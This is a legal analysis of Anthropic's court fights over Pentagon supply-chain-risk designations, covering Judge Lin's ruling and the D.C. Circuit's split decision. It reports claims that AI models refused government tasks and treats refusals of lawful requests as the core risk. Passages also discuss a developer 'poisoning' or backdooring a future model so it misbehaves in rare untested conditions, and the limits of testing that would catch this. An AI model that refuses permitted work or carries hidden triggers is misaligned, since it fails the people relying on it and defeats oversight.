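Congress wrote what became § 3252 in 2010, when it was worried that a globalised technology industry left military networks open to attack. The statute defines supply chain risk as the danger that an adversary "may sabotage" a national security system, "maliciously introduce unwanted function" into it or otherwise subvert it. The interference can happen at any stage from design to maintenance, but its purpose or effect must be to spy on, disrupt or otherwise degrade the system.

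Michael argued in his memorandum on the designation that Anthropic's usage limits met this definition. He wrote that Anthropic was seeking "an operational veto" by restricting the military more than the law did. Lin held that the definition covers "covert acts or hacks", not public positions on contract terms. A buyer can read a usage limit before signing and go elsewhere, but has no such choice about malicious code hidden in a product. The statute's history supports her interpretation, since the Senate committee wrote about counterfeit parts and malicious code, and the Department's own 2012 instructions described the threat as "foreign intelligence, terrorists, or other hostile elements".

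In court, government lawyers made a different argument, that Anthropic's public statements and one executive's question about a military operation were signs that the company might turn to sabotage if it did not get its way. The statute's wording gives this argument some support. It refers to what an adversary "may" do, so the Secretary need not wait for an attack, and Congress did not define "adversary".

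Lin replied that the government had not explained its "inferential leap" from open disagreement to secret sabotage. She reasoned that the requirement that a designation be "necessary" would mean nothing if a Secretary could designate any supplier he considered arrogant or hard to trust. The Department would also have little reason to use the ordinary exclusion rules, which give contractors more protection. Lin's interpretation is better. A risk does not have to be certain, but some fact must point to covert interference, and Anthropic had put its objections in writing to the people it was supposedly going to deceive.

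### The evidence about Claude Gov

The government's only explanation for the three acts was Michael's four-page memorandum. He dated it Monday 2 March, after Trump and Hegseth had announced their decisions. He warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour "in the middle of ongoing warfighting operations". He also wrote that the model might contain backdoors and could "drift" as Anthropic introduced new data. The record did not describe any technical means by which Anthropic could do these things.

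Anthropic answered with sworn statements from its chief science officer and its head of public sector business, Thiyagu Ramasamy, who confirmed that the company cannot access, alter or shut down a copy of Claude on the Department's systems. The copy is also static, so Anthropic could change its behaviour only by training a complete replacement, which the Department would test before installing. The testers use prompts that imitate real tasks and compare the model's answers with those of people and a baseline model. Anthropic responds to their feedback but does not run or supervise the tests.

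Government lawyers offered no evidence against this account, and the government's explanation of the danger changed. On 17 March Michael swore that Anthropic's leaders were "reasonably likely" to alter Claude or shut it off before or during an operation. A week later, his second sworn statement discussed only the risk from new versions. By the summer, government lawyers were telling Lin that access to a running model was "not DoW's true concern". They now feared that Anthropic would "poison" a future version.

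This later argument is more serious, because testers learn only how a model responds to the prompts they try, and a developer could in principle train a model to misbehave in rare conditions that the testers had not thought of. Lin found that the government had given no evidence that the Department's tests would miss a hidden flaw, though she did not find that they would catch every one. The government had audited the Anthropic technology it already used and did not claim to have found anything malicious. It also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other opaque AI model, so its argument applied equally to the vendors it kept.

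The government's other dealings with Anthropic also weakened its case. On the morning of 4 March, a day after Hegseth signed the designation, Michael emailed Amodei that they were "very close" to a deal. In April, Anthropic began offering its new Mythos model for defensive cybersecurity, and Amodei and senior White House officials discussed working together. According to news reports in the court record, the National Security Agency and NASA started using the model.

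An agency could reasonably use Mythos to look for software flaws while refusing to rely on Claude in combat, but the government offered no evidence that it had drawn this distinction. The March email is harder to explain because it concerned the same military work from which the Department had just excluded Anthropic, and Michael sent it two days after calling the company an "unacceptable national security threat".

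### Retaliation for speech

The government may refuse to buy from a company for many reasons, but under the First Amendment it may not punish the company for what it says. To prove retaliation, Anthropic had to show three things:

1. It had engaged in protected speech.
2. The government's response would discourage a person of ordinary firmness from continuing to speak.
3. The speech was a substantial motive for the response.

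If Anthropic proved all three, the government could still win by showing that it would have done the same thing anyway.

Government lawyers argued that a company's statements about a contract it is negotiating are not protected speech. Lin disagreed because Anthropic had been publicly discussing how far the government should go in using frontier AI. She relied on *Janus v. AFSCME* (2018), in which the Supreme Court recognised that contract talks between the government and a union can raise matters of great public concern. She also cited *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024), in which the Court allowed a claim that a state regulator had attacked a gun-rights group's speech by pressuring companies that did business with the group.

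The government did not dispute that its measures could discourage speech. Thirty-eight people who worked on AI told the court in a brief that the measures threatened open debate among the experts best placed to understand the technology.

Most of the argument was about motive. Hegseth had accused Anthropic of "a master class in arrogance and betrayal", and both he and Trump said the company had tried to "strong-arm" the military. Lin took that phrase to mean public pressure, since the private talks had been respectful and Amodei had offered to help the Department change vendors. Her reading is open to challenge, because Trump's complaint that Anthropic wanted to make the Department "obey their Terms of Service" sounds more like an objection to the contract.

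Michael's memorandum is better evidence of a retaliatory motive. He was supposed to be assessing a security risk, and he wrote that the risk had grown because Anthropic was using the talks for "public relations" and behaving in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press".

The government replied that it would have made the same decision if Anthropic had refused the contract terms privately. Amodei had campaigned for AI safety for years without penalty, and the government acted only after he rejected an any-lawful-use clause. Hegseth's ultimatum supports this reply, because he threatened the designation on 24 February, two days before Amodei publicly refused to sign. Lin answered that the Department had worked with Anthropic under the same limits for about two years. Nobody there had mentioned a supply chain risk until the disagreement appeared in the newspapers in January and February.

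Lin also thought the government had undermined its own reply. Its lawyers had said that Anthropic might secretly tamper with Claude whatever rights the contract gave the Department, and she took this as a concession that signing would not have saved the company. That overstates the position in February, when Hegseth had offered to spare Anthropic if it signed. Still, the government could not easily argue both that it acted because Anthropic would not sign and that it acted because it had stopped trusting the company. The first argument gave it a better defence against the retaliation claim but no evidence of sabotage, which § 3252 requires. The second relied mainly on Anthropic's public criticism as evidence that the company was untrustworthy.

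### The more lenient test for contractors

Courts give the government more freedom when it deals with its own employees. In *Pickering v. Board of Education* (1968), a school board had dismissed a teacher for criticising it in a letter to a newspaper. The Supreme Court ruled for the teacher but told courts to weigh an employee's right to speak against the government's interest in running its services efficiently. In *Board of County Commissioners v. Umbehr* (1996), the Court extended this test to independent contractors. The government wanted Lin to apply the same test to Anthropic.

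Lin held that *Pickering* did not apply because the government had acted as a sovereign. *Pickering* covers decisions such as ending a contract or refusing to award one. Trump and Hegseth had barred Anthropic from all federal work, ordered private companies to stop dealing with it, and publicly made an example of it. The government's lawyer agreed at the hearing that *Pickering* covers only decisions to start, keep or end a contract.

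She applied the test anyway and reached the same result. National security is a very weighty interest, but the measures went much further than a fear of sabotage could justify. For example, the risk of a sabotaged model in a weapons system would be no reason to stop the Federal Housing Finance Agency from using Claude.

At the hearing on 30 July, which Parloff covered live in *Anthropic v. U.S. Department of War* (2026), the government's lawyer was asked whether ending a contract solely to stop public criticism of the President would violate the First Amendment. The lawyer would not answer yes or no. Lin wrote that earlier cases had already settled the point, since criticism of the government is central to what the First Amendment protects.

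### No notice and no chance to answer

The Fifth Amendment requires due process before the government takes away someone's liberty or property. Under what courts call the "stigma-plus" doctrine, a company that claims damage to its reputation must also show that it lost some legal right or status. In the classic example, *Wisconsin v. Constantineau* (1971), a police chief had posted notices in shops naming a woman as an excessive drinker, which made it illegal to sell her alcohol. The Supreme Court held that she should have been notified and given a hearing first.

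Anthropic met both parts of the test. The government had officially treated it as an adversary of the United States, and the company had lost the right to compete for federal work. Government lawyers pointed out that Anthropic's revenue had kept growing in the spring. Lin gave this little weight because she had temporarily blocked the measures on 26 March, before most of that growth.

The judge then weighed Anthropic's interest, the risk of a mistake and the burden a fairer procedure would put on the government. The risk of a mistake was obvious, because Michael had misunderstood whether Anthropic could control a running model, and the company could have corrected him in a letter. Anthropic did not learn the factual basis for the designation until it sued.

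A real emergency can excuse the lack of notice. The government may freeze a suspected terrorist group's funds before hearing objections, because a warning would let the group move the money. The Department showed no similar urgency. It planned to keep using Claude for up to six months, and it controlled when any new version was installed. It also had no secrets to protect, since it later filed its entire record on the public docket.

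Lin relied heavily on *Hesai v. Department of Defense*, which the D.C. Circuit had decided nine days earlier. That court held that the Department should have given Hesai notice and a chance to respond before listing it as a "Chinese military company". Lin saw no reason to give an American supplier less protection. She accepted that the government could lawfully make many Section 3252 designations without warning, because the targets would often be foreign companies without due process rights or the threat would be urgent.

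### The contractor boycott

Anthropic also sued under the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946. That law lets courts set aside a federal agency's decision if the agency exceeded its legal authority, skipped a required procedure or acted in an "arbitrary" or "capricious" way, which roughly means without a reasoned explanation.

The order to military contractors was the easiest to strike down. Section 3252 lets the Secretary keep a supplier out of certain sensitive systems, but it does not let him forbid contractors from doing unrelated business with that supplier. Government lawyers conceded that no statute supported the order. They argued that Hegseth could not have meant what he wrote, because he had no power to order it, and that a social media post was not a final decision a court could review.

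Lin rejected that reading of the post. Hegseth had written that the order took effect immediately and that "This decision is final." He never withdrew it, and in March the government's lawyer declined to agree to an injunction against it. Lin also noted that the Department could enforce the order without defending it in court, because its wide freedom to choose contractors would let it quietly stop giving work to companies that kept dealing with Anthropic. Law firms were already advising military contractors that it might be safest to reconsider their relationship with the company.

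This is the most important part of the judgment for other vendors. A company can survive losing the Department's business, but few could survive if every business that sells to the Department had to stop dealing with them. If courts could not review such an order because it was obviously illegal, a Secretary could do the damage quickly and disclaim the legal consequences later.

### Missing steps and signs of pretext

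The designation had more legal support because Congress had authorised the Secretary to make such findings. But it did not meet the definition, and it had serious procedural defects.

Hegseth made the required finding about less intrusive measures in one stock sentence. Section 3252 also required him to explain to Congress which alternatives he had considered, but his six letters to congressional committees were identical and discussed none. Michael wrote the risk assessment in place of the Under Secretary for Intelligence, while he was still negotiating with Anthropic. He explained that his office had taken over this work for AI in a reorganisation, but the Department had not changed the regulation.

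Government lawyers argued that these errors were harmless because Hegseth was committed to his decision. Lin answered that Hegseth might have changed his mind with better information, and that Congress might have objected if he had told it what the law required him to disclose.

The lawyers also argued that ordinary procurement rules could not protect the Department from Anthropic as a subcontractor. Michael's memorandum did not mention this problem. Lin pointed to a rule that stops contractors from giving most subcontracts above $45,000 to companies the government has suspended or debarred. But the rule has an exception for off-the-shelf commercial products, which might cover some versions of Claude. More simply, the Department could have added a term to each sensitive contract barring the contractor from using Claude for that work.

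Lin also found signs that the security explanation was a pretext. She relied on *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019), in which the Supreme Court rejected the government's stated reason for adding a citizenship question to the census because it did not match the evidence of how officials had made the decision. Hegseth ordered the designation on a Friday, Michael produced its factual basis on Monday, and Hegseth signed it on Tuesday. The only earlier document was a contractor's background report dated 26 February, two days after the ultimatum, and it contained no evidence of the alleged risks.

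An official may start with a preferred outcome, as the agency's leaders did in *Biden v. Texas* (2022), where the Supreme Court upheld the agency's decision. But that agency had spent six weeks reconsidering, while the Department took two working days.

### The other agencies

A separate provision, 5 U.S.C. § 558, bars agencies from imposing sanctions or issuing orders unless the law authorises them. Anthropic invoked it against the agencies that carried out Trump's order. The agencies replied that they were only doing "internal IT housekeeping", choosing between optional AI products.

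An agency would have a good defence if it had dropped a chatbot because staff preferred another one, but these agencies had announced within hours or days that they were acting on the President's instructions. Lin held that they could not lawfully carry out an order that was unconstitutional retaliation. She ruled against the Department and eight others, including the Treasury, the State Department and GSA. Five more, including NASA and the Department of Veterans Affairs, won on this claim because the record did not show that they had made a final decision. Anthropic conceded that several other defendants, such as the Federal Reserve Board, had not taken part.

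### Why the claim against the President's order failed

Anthropic lost only one of its five claims outright, the claim that Trump's order to the agencies was ultra vires because neither Congress nor the Constitution gave him the power to issue it. Lin accepted the rule from *Youngstown* that a President's order needs authority from one or the other, and that a court can stop agencies from carrying out an order without it. But she held that Anthropic had not shown that this order lacked such authority.

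Anthropic could have shown this by identifying a procurement statute that the order violated, the approach taken by the states that challenged the minimum wage rule in *Nebraska v. Su*. Anthropic did cite four provisions on federal purchasing, some of which let agencies exclude a supplier from a competition for listed reasons, such as keeping a second source in business. But it cited them only as examples and did not claim that Trump had violated any of them. Under *Dalton v. Specter*, an allegation that a President has exceeded his powers under a statute is not automatically a constitutional claim.

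Anthropic could also have shown that the order went beyond the President's own constitutional powers. For this, Lin required it to prove that Trump had clearly exceeded "any background constitutional authority". The company mentioned Congress's control of spending only in passing. It also called the order a punishment, which Lin had already dealt with under the First Amendment.

The claim therefore failed because Anthropic had not argued it fully enough. Lin named no law that authorised Trump's order. She left open whether a President may ban a supplier from the whole government for a legitimate reason, where that power would come from, and whether he would have to follow the statutes on competition and the rules for excluding contractors. The President's command of the armed forces might support a ban on using a model in weapons, but it is hard to see how it could support a ban on using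 one in housing finance. The 1949 law on federal purchasing is a more natural source for a government-wide ban, though only if the ban had a plausible connection with economy and efficiency.

Agencies still cannot carry out the February order, because it was retaliation and Anthropic had no chance to respond. The open issue of presidential power would matter if a President banned a vendor in neutral language, after giving it notice and listening to its answer. The vendor might then have no retaliation or due process claim, and would need to argue that the President lacked the power to ban it. That argument would do better than Anthropic's if it relied on a specific statute. Other courts could also disagree with Lin, because a district court's decision does not bind them.

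### Whether trust is a military judgment

The government's best objection is that a judge should not decide whom the military can trust. The Department depends on AI systems that nobody can fully inspect, and it would suffer the consequences if a supplier proved unreliable in a war. Its lawyers argued that it has special expertise in predicting such risks and that Lin's review should therefore be "most deferential".

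The D.C. Circuit was more receptive to this view in the parallel case over the Section 4713 designation. In April, it refused to suspend that designation and warned against "judicial management of how, and through whom," the Department obtains AI during a conflict (quoted by the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse).

The objection is persuasive about buying. A commander who doubts a supplier should not have to prove those doubts to a judge before choosing another one, and Lin did not ask for that. But the Department also made an official finding under a statute that sets conditions for such a finding, and whether it met those conditions is a legal question. It also takes no military expertise to know whether officials considered alternatives or told Congress about them. The objection does not justify the contractor boycott, and the government did not try to justify it either.

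A more promising objection on appeal is that Lin treated the three acts as one campaign. The government's lawyer had agreed that she should consider them together, but doing so let the most extreme act influence her view of the narrowest, the designation. Taken alone, the designation controlled only what went into the military's own sensitive systems. That resembles an ordinary decision about a contractor, so *Pickering* might apply and the security interest would count for more. The government would still have to explain why the designation met the statutory definition and why Hegseth had skipped required steps.

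It could also cite *American Federation of Government Employees v. Trump*, a 2026 decision of the Ninth Circuit, the appeals court above Lin's. That court upheld an executive order despite hostile remarks about unions in the accompanying talking points, because the order had a legitimate basis in national security. Lin distinguished the case because Trump and Hegseth had put their hostility in the orders themselves. The distinction is sound, but it suggests that a more careful administration could have avoided much of the evidence against it by keeping such hostility out of its orders.

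Michael also disputed the facts in Lin's preliminary ruling in March, calling it "a disgrace" with "dozens of factual errors", according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Wins Court Order Pausing Trump Ban on AI Tool*. The government had until the summer to correct the record, but it left most of Anthropic's evidence unanswered, including the account of how Claude Gov works.

### What the Department may still do, and the appeal

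In the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Preliminary Injunction Order* (2026), Lin wrote that the Department did not have to use Anthropic's products and could switch to other AI providers, as long as it followed the law. MeriTalk reported that the August judgment left the Department the same freedom. The Department can let a contract expire, end one under its terms, or insist on an any-lawful-use clause in the next. It may not do these things to punish criticism, although a vendor would struggle to prove that motive if officials did not disclose their reasons.

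On the day of the judgment, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California issued a separate order on remedies. Lin declared that the government's actions had violated the First Amendment, the Fifth Amendment's guarantee of due process and the Administrative Procedure Act. She set aside the designation and sent it back to the Department, and also set aside the contractor boycott and the steps other agencies had taken to carry out Trump's order.

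The government had argued that Lin needed only to set these decisions aside, without adding an injunction. She issued a permanent injunction anyway, because agencies could otherwise have gone back to enforcing the President's order. It binds the agencies but not Trump, who was not a party to the case. She refused to delay it by seven days, noting that the government had complied with the March injunction for five months without identifying any harm.

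The judgment did not restore Anthropic's access to defence work, because the company's designation under a separate statute, Section 4713, still excluded it. The D.C. Circuit upheld that designation on 25 September, according to Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

The government had appealed against the March injunction on 2 April. The Ninth Circuit granted the government's request to pause that appeal until the D.C. Circuit case was resolved, and told the government to file a further motion within 21 days after that. The appeal was still open in October. A final judgment normally replaces a preliminary injunction, so the government would have to appeal against the August judgment to overturn Lin's ruling. It ordinarily had 60 days to do so, until 26 October, and was not publicly known to have appealed by the middle of that month.

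## The second designation and the D.C. Circuit ruling

Hegseth had excluded Anthropic under two statutes, and Judge Lin could review only one of the exclusions. The other rested on 41 U.S.C. § 4713, part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. The D.C. Circuit upheld the Section 4713 designation by two votes to one on 25 September 2026. It read the law as covering a vendor that openly limits what its product will do, even if the vendor means no harm.

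Congress passed the law after warnings about Kaspersky Lab, a Russian antivirus company, and the Chinese telecoms companies Huawei and ZTE. Section 4713 lets the head of any federal agency refuse to contract with a supplier and stop the agency's contractors from using that supplier on agency work. The agency head must first find in writing that national security requires the exclusion and that no milder step is reasonably available. A supplier has 60 days to challenge the exclusion and can do so only in the D.C. Circuit, so Anthropic needed two lawsuits to fight what was in practice one decision.

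### From the March notice to the May hearing

Hegseth made his finding on 3 March, and Anthropic received notice by email the next day. On 6 March the Department's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products "as soon as practical" and within 180 days, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). That deadline fell on 2 September. Notice & Comment, a blog on administrative law, observed that the Department had invoked a rarely used statute when it could have ended the relationship through ordinary procurement.

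On 11 March Anthropic asked the court to suspend the designation until it decided the case. The company gave evidence that it might lose contracts worth hundreds of millions or billions of dollars, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse. It also pointed out that the Department wanted to keep using Claude for up to six months while forbidding its contractors to do the same.

The court refused on 8 April to suspend the designation. Before suspending an official decision, judges usually weigh the challenger's chance of winning, the harm it would suffer in the meantime, the harm to others and the public interest. In its four-page order, the panel focused on the harms, weighing a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against the danger of judges managing the military's supply of AI "during an active military conflict", as quoted in the Washington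 Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation*. The docket records no dissent, even from Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, who later sided with Anthropic.

The Supreme Court had taken a similar approach in *Winter v. NRDC* (2008), when it lifted limits that lower courts had placed on the navy's sonar training to protect whales. But those limits directly restricted how the navy trained, whereas the Department could still have declined to buy Claude if the designation had been suspended. Contractors could have kept using Claude in their work for the Department, but the Department could have addressed that in each contract. The order therefore overstated how much control a suspension would have given judges over military purchasing.

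The panel did agree to expedite the case, and it heard argument on 19 May. Fifteen outside groups filed briefs supporting Anthropic, including 149 former judges, former Secretary of Defense Leon Panetta, and employees of OpenAI and Google. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute filed the only outside brief supporting the Department.

Judges Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao, both Trump appointees, doubted at the hearing that they could second-guess Hegseth. "This is a fundamental black box," Rao said of the model, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Katsas was willing to "forget about the concern about the kill switch in real time", because the Department would still rely on an unpredictable model. Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) noted that all AI models are opaque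 in this way. Sharon Swingle, representing the government, suggested that the main problem was trust and warned of a "very real prospect of new red lines".

### How the two definitions differ

Congress plainly modelled the 2018 definition of supply chain risk on the older one in § 3252, but it changed several words.

| | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Who might cause the harm | "an adversary" | "any person" |
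| What they might do | Sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, or "otherwise subvert" | Sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, extract data, or "otherwise manipulate" |
| With what effect | To surveil, deny, disrupt or "otherwise degrade" | To surveil, deny, disrupt or "otherwise manipulate" |
| What the law protects | National security systems | Information technology and the data on it |
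| Who can use the law | The Secretary of Defense and the secretaries of the armed services | The head of any executive agency |

The words "any person" in § 4713 removed one of Anthropic's best arguments. To use § 3252, the government had to treat an American company with a Top Secret clearance as an adversary, but § 4713 did not require this.

But "any person" must still "manipulate" something, and the outcome of the case depended on what that word means. "Manipulate" can mean handling a tool skilfully or deceiving a person, whereas "subvert" has no neutral sense. If Congress used "manipulate" neutrally, a vendor could create a supply chain risk by designing its product in a way the government disliked. If Congress meant underhand interference, Anthropic's limits were no more a supply chain risk under the 2018 law than under the older one.

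Katsas, writing for himself and Rao, chose the neutral sense. He relied on definitions of "manipulate" as "to skillfully arrange, operate, or control" and "deny" as "to decline to grant or allow", both quoted in CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026). CCIA, a trade association for technology companies, supported Anthropic in court and is critical of the ruling.

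The majority said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the narrower wording of § 3252, so the courts did not contradict each other on the meaning of the two statutes.

### Why the majority thought Claude was a risk

Katsas reasoned that Anthropic manipulates Claude's design when it trains the model to avoid certain tasks, and that it denies the Department a function when Claude refuses a task. He accepted that Anthropic had "noble intentions", but wrote that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it".

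Much of the evidence came from Anthropic. Katsas's opinion, available in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, describes how the company has stopped Claude from helping to make biological, chemical and nuclear weapons. It also quotes Amodei's view that training Claude on broad principles gives it an "identity, character, values, and personality". Anthropic regards this training as a safety measure, but the majority took it as evidence that a private company was deciding in advance what the model would do for the military.

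The opinion adds that Claude's restrictions had stopped it from performing tasks for government users "on more than one occasion". In one known example, Claude refused requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention in 2025, but the agency was using the commercial version, so the refusals are weak evidence about Claude Gov.

Anthropic's main factual defence was that it had no "back door or remote 'kill switch'" for interfering with an installed model. Katsas did not need to reject this. An installed copy of Claude does not change, but it soon falls behind newer models, and the Department "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber". The Department would therefore have to install new versions, and Anthropic would have decided during training how each one behaved.

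This description of how vendors influence a model is correct, and it explains why the evidence that had helped Anthropic in California did not help it in Washington. Lin had asked whether Anthropic might secretly sabotage a future version, and the government had little evidence that it would, but Katsas asked only whether Anthropic would shape one, which every developer does.

The argument is much weaker as proof of danger. The Department tests each new version before installing it, and could keep the old one for a few months if the new one refused too much. The two limits were also contract terms, and a contract term does not by itself make a model refuse anything. If the Department feared that Claude would stop working during an operation, the most useful evidence would have been tests showing which military tasks Claude Gov refused.

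In his memorandum, Michael relied instead on doubts about the company. He cited its refusal to accept all lawful uses, its power to change the model's "guardrails and model weights", and the Anthropic executive's question about the Venezuela operation. The majority considered this "ample support" for the exclusion.

### A clean break, and how far the judges deferred

Hegseth also had to find that less intrusive measures were not reasonably available. The Department could have kept Claude out of weapons and surveillance systems but allowed it for office work, or told individual contractors which projects could not use it. Katsas held that Hegseth could make "a clean break" to avoid the "delay, expense, and uncertainty" of examining how each prime contractor might use Claude.

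The military has thousands of contractors, and a rule with many exceptions is hard to police. That is a good reason to exclude Claude from every system that supports operations, but not from a contractor's work on, say, a maintenance manual, where a refusal would delay someone by a few minutes. Under the statute, an agency head must decide whether a milder measure is reasonably available. If avoiding extra work is always a sufficient reason to say no, the agency head will almost never have to choose one.

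The majority gave the Department "more deference" because the case involved "assessments of national security". Courts have good reasons to defer to the military's predictions about whether a supplier will be reliable in a war, but less reason to defer on the meaning of a statute, which they have had to interpret for themselves since *Loper Bright*. According to CCIA, the majority did interpret § 4713 for itself, working through the provision's grammar in detail.

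Once "manipulate" covered ordinary training, Anthropic had admitted the conduct that created the risk, which left the court little to defer on. The remaining issues were how serious the risk was and what to do about it. Katsas treated those as Hegseth's responsibility and found that he "did not transgress any limits on his authority". Even Thayer, the Department's ally in the case, had written in August that national security "cannot become a phrase that ends judicial review". The D.C. Circuit did review the designation, but under a definition that Anthropic could hardly have fallen outside.

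### The skipped notice

Under § 4713, an agency must normally notify the supplier and let it respond before the agency head decides. The agency head may postpone the notice if an "urgent national security interest" requires immediate action, but must then give it as soon as practicable. Hegseth relied on this exception.

Anthropic argued that there was no real urgency. The majority held that any mistake was harmless because Anthropic was later able to challenge the decision. On 19 March the Department sent a further notice with the material behind the decision. Anthropic responded, and on 3 June Hegseth refused to reconsider. The court reasoned that a company that had "already mounted a failed challenge" could not show that an earlier challenge would have helped.

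The dates make this less convincing. The Department sent its supporting material on the day its lawyers filed their brief opposing a suspension of the designation. Hegseth rejected Anthropic's response two weeks after the May hearing. By then, reversing himself would have meant abandoning a case his lawyers had just argued. An official in that position is less open to persuasion than one who has not yet decided.

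The D.C. Circuit has been stricter about new regulations. In *Sugar Cane Growers v. Veneman* (2002), the Agriculture Department had skipped public comment on a programme that paid farmers to destroy part of their sugar crop. The court held that a complete failure to invite comments is not harmless if there is any uncertainty about its effect. Excluding one supplier is different from writing a general rule, and Anthropic did eventually receive an individual answer. But if a later response always makes up for a missing notice, an agency can ignore the order the statute requires and fix the omission once someone sues.

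The majority also rejected Anthropic's due process claim, and on this claim it did accept that the Department needed to act quickly. Lin had found no such emergency, partly because the Department planned to keep using Claude for months. That plan is equally relevant to the D.C. Circuit case. On 11 September, nine days after the 180-day limit expired, the Department was still moving the last of its classified work off Claude.

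### A contract refusal or a punishment for speech

The judges in California and Washington disagreed most directly about motive. Katsas agreed that Anthropic's advocacy on AI safety is protected speech, but found that it did not cause the exclusion. In his view, the Department acted because of Anthropic's "refusal to assent to a contract term that the Department deemed essential". In its April order, reprinted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026), the panel had already called the company's refusal the impetus for the decision.

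The two courts considered different acts. Lin considered the President's ban on all federal use and Hegseth's order to military contractors, both of which went far beyond what a contract dispute could explain. The D.C. Circuit reviewed only an exclusion from the Department's own supply chain, which is a natural response to a failed negotiation.

Katsas and Lin also described the speech differently. Katsas asked whether the Department had punished Anthropic for its "support for greater governmental regulation of AI technology". It probably had not, because Anthropic had been calling for regulation throughout the time the Department was buying Claude. Lin asked whether the government had punished the company for criticising the Department publicly during the talks. The complaints about the press in Michael's memorandum are good evidence that it had.

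The broad reading of the statute made the government's explanation easier to accept. A refusal to sign is not a supply chain risk under § 3252, so it could not justify a designation. But under the majority's reading of § 4713, a vendor that refuses to sign and builds its own limits into its product is a supply chain risk for that reason. Officials who want to punish a critic can now cite that refusal as a lawful ground for a designation. Law360's *DC Circ. Anthropic Ruling Could Chill Contractor Speech* reports that the decision could make contractors more careful about publicising disputes with the Department.

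### Judge Henderson's dissent

Henderson, whom President George H. W. Bush appointed to the court in 1990, confined her dissent to the meaning of "supply chain risk". She used the same rules of interpretation as the majority but reached the opposite result.

Henderson first used the surrounding words to interpret "manipulate". The statute refers to a person who may "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, extract data, or otherwise manipulate" a product. Courts often assume that a general word at the end of a list covers only things like those before it. Sabotage and malicious code are hostile and usually secret, so she read "manipulate" as limited to "intentionally subversive acts, carried out through deceptive means".

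The history of the law supported her. She concluded that Congress had been worried about "nefarious actors" who get into government systems through what the government buys. Kevin Frazier (2026) similarly argues in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* that the majority relied on a dictionary for key parts of its ruling when Congress's own words described different threats.

Henderson also objected that the majority's definition did not fit the statute's idea of risk, which concerns what a person "may" do. A vendor that openly enforces its contract will certainly restrict its product, so on the majority's reading it poses "not only a risk but a certainty" of manipulation. A law about hidden dangers would then apply most clearly to companies that are open about their restrictions. She concluded that Congress had not meant to reach "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement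 of restrictions" that the government dislikes.

The majority has some support in the text. "Maliciously" modifies only one verb in the list, which suggests that Congress knew how to require a bad motive when it wanted one. The phrase "extract data" includes no motive. Congress also replaced "adversary" and "subvert" in the 2010 wording with broader words, and judges normally assume that such changes are deliberate.

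Even so, Henderson's reading is better. If "manipulate" means arrange or control, every software company manipulates the design of its product so as to manipulate how it functions, and the words "sabotage" and "maliciously" add nothing. The Supreme Court avoided a similar result in *Fischer v. United States* (2024), where it read a ban on "otherwise" obstructing an official proceeding narrowly because the words just before it were about tampering with evidence. "Any person" still has a purpose on Henderson's reading, since it covers a criminal gang or a dishonest employee with no link to a foreign power.

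### Her warning about the next vendor

Henderson predicted that whoever replaced Anthropic would have to accept the Secretary's demands or "risk being designated a national security threat". OpenAI's agreement is a good test of this prediction, because OpenAI took on classified work that Anthropic had hoped to keep and still obtained some usage limits.

Under the majority's definitions, OpenAI is at least as exposed to designation as Anthropic. OpenAI can update its safety software while the Department is using the service, whereas Anthropic could do nothing to an installed copy of Claude. If declining to allow a function is enough to meet those definitions, OpenAI can do so more quickly and directly than Anthropic. Google reportedly agreed to adjust its safety settings on request, but its models are also trained to refuse some requests.

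The Department has not treated these companies as risks. It accepted OpenAI's limits and then bought more from the company, and it is not publicly known to have used § 4713 against any other AI vendor. So the prediction has not matched the Department's behavior, though it is right about the power the Department now has. That power matters most when a contract comes up for renewal.

Suppose the Department asks OpenAI in 2027 to give up its promise about purchased data, and OpenAI refuses. Even before the September ruling, the Department could have let the agreement lapse. Since the ruling, it can also threaten to exclude OpenAI from every subcontract, which would also end the company's defence sales through Microsoft, Palantir and other contractors. OpenAI could not defend itself by showing that it had been honest about its limits, because the majority does not require dishonesty for an exclusion.

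### Whether the majority's reading has a stopping point

The statute covers only information technology, so a Secretary could not use it against a company that refuses to sell boots. The agency head must also connect the exclusion to national security, put the findings in writing and notify Congress. A court can still set aside a designation that has no supporting evidence or that punishes speech.

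Katsas's reasoning suggests another limit. The majority emphasised that Anthropic "encodes restrictions into Claude", so it alters the product as well as writing terms. A vendor that sets a usage limit only in its contract, and cannot enforce it technically, arguably manipulates nothing. This distinction would protect an ordinary software company whose licence forbids some uses. It would not help AI companies much, because almost every frontier model is trained to refuse some requests, and a cloud provider can enforce its terms by closing an account, as Microsoft did with Unit 8200.

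The best defence of the ruling starts with the soldier who depends on the model. If the model refuses a lawful request during an attack, the soldier is in the same danger whether the developer was hostile or acting on principle, and whether or not it announced the restriction in advance. Henderson's reading would treat a vendor that secretly planned to disable its product in wartime as a supply chain risk, but not one that planned to do so openly. The exclusion is also milder than many of the government's other options, since it takes no property and leaves Anthropic free to sell to everyone else. A buyer that does not trust a product should be able to keep it out of its systems, including as part of something a contractor has built. Congress can change the definition if it thinks it is too wide.

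This justifies giving the Department a power to exclude unsuitable software, but it does not show that § 4713 grants that power. The Department already had ordinary ways to avoid a product whose limits it disliked, including a term in its prime contracts barring contractors from using certain models. Section 4713 adds an official finding of danger to national security and an exception that let Hegseth act before hearing from the company. Those make sense against a suspected saboteur, who might exploit a warning, but Anthropic had explained its restrictions to the Department in writing.

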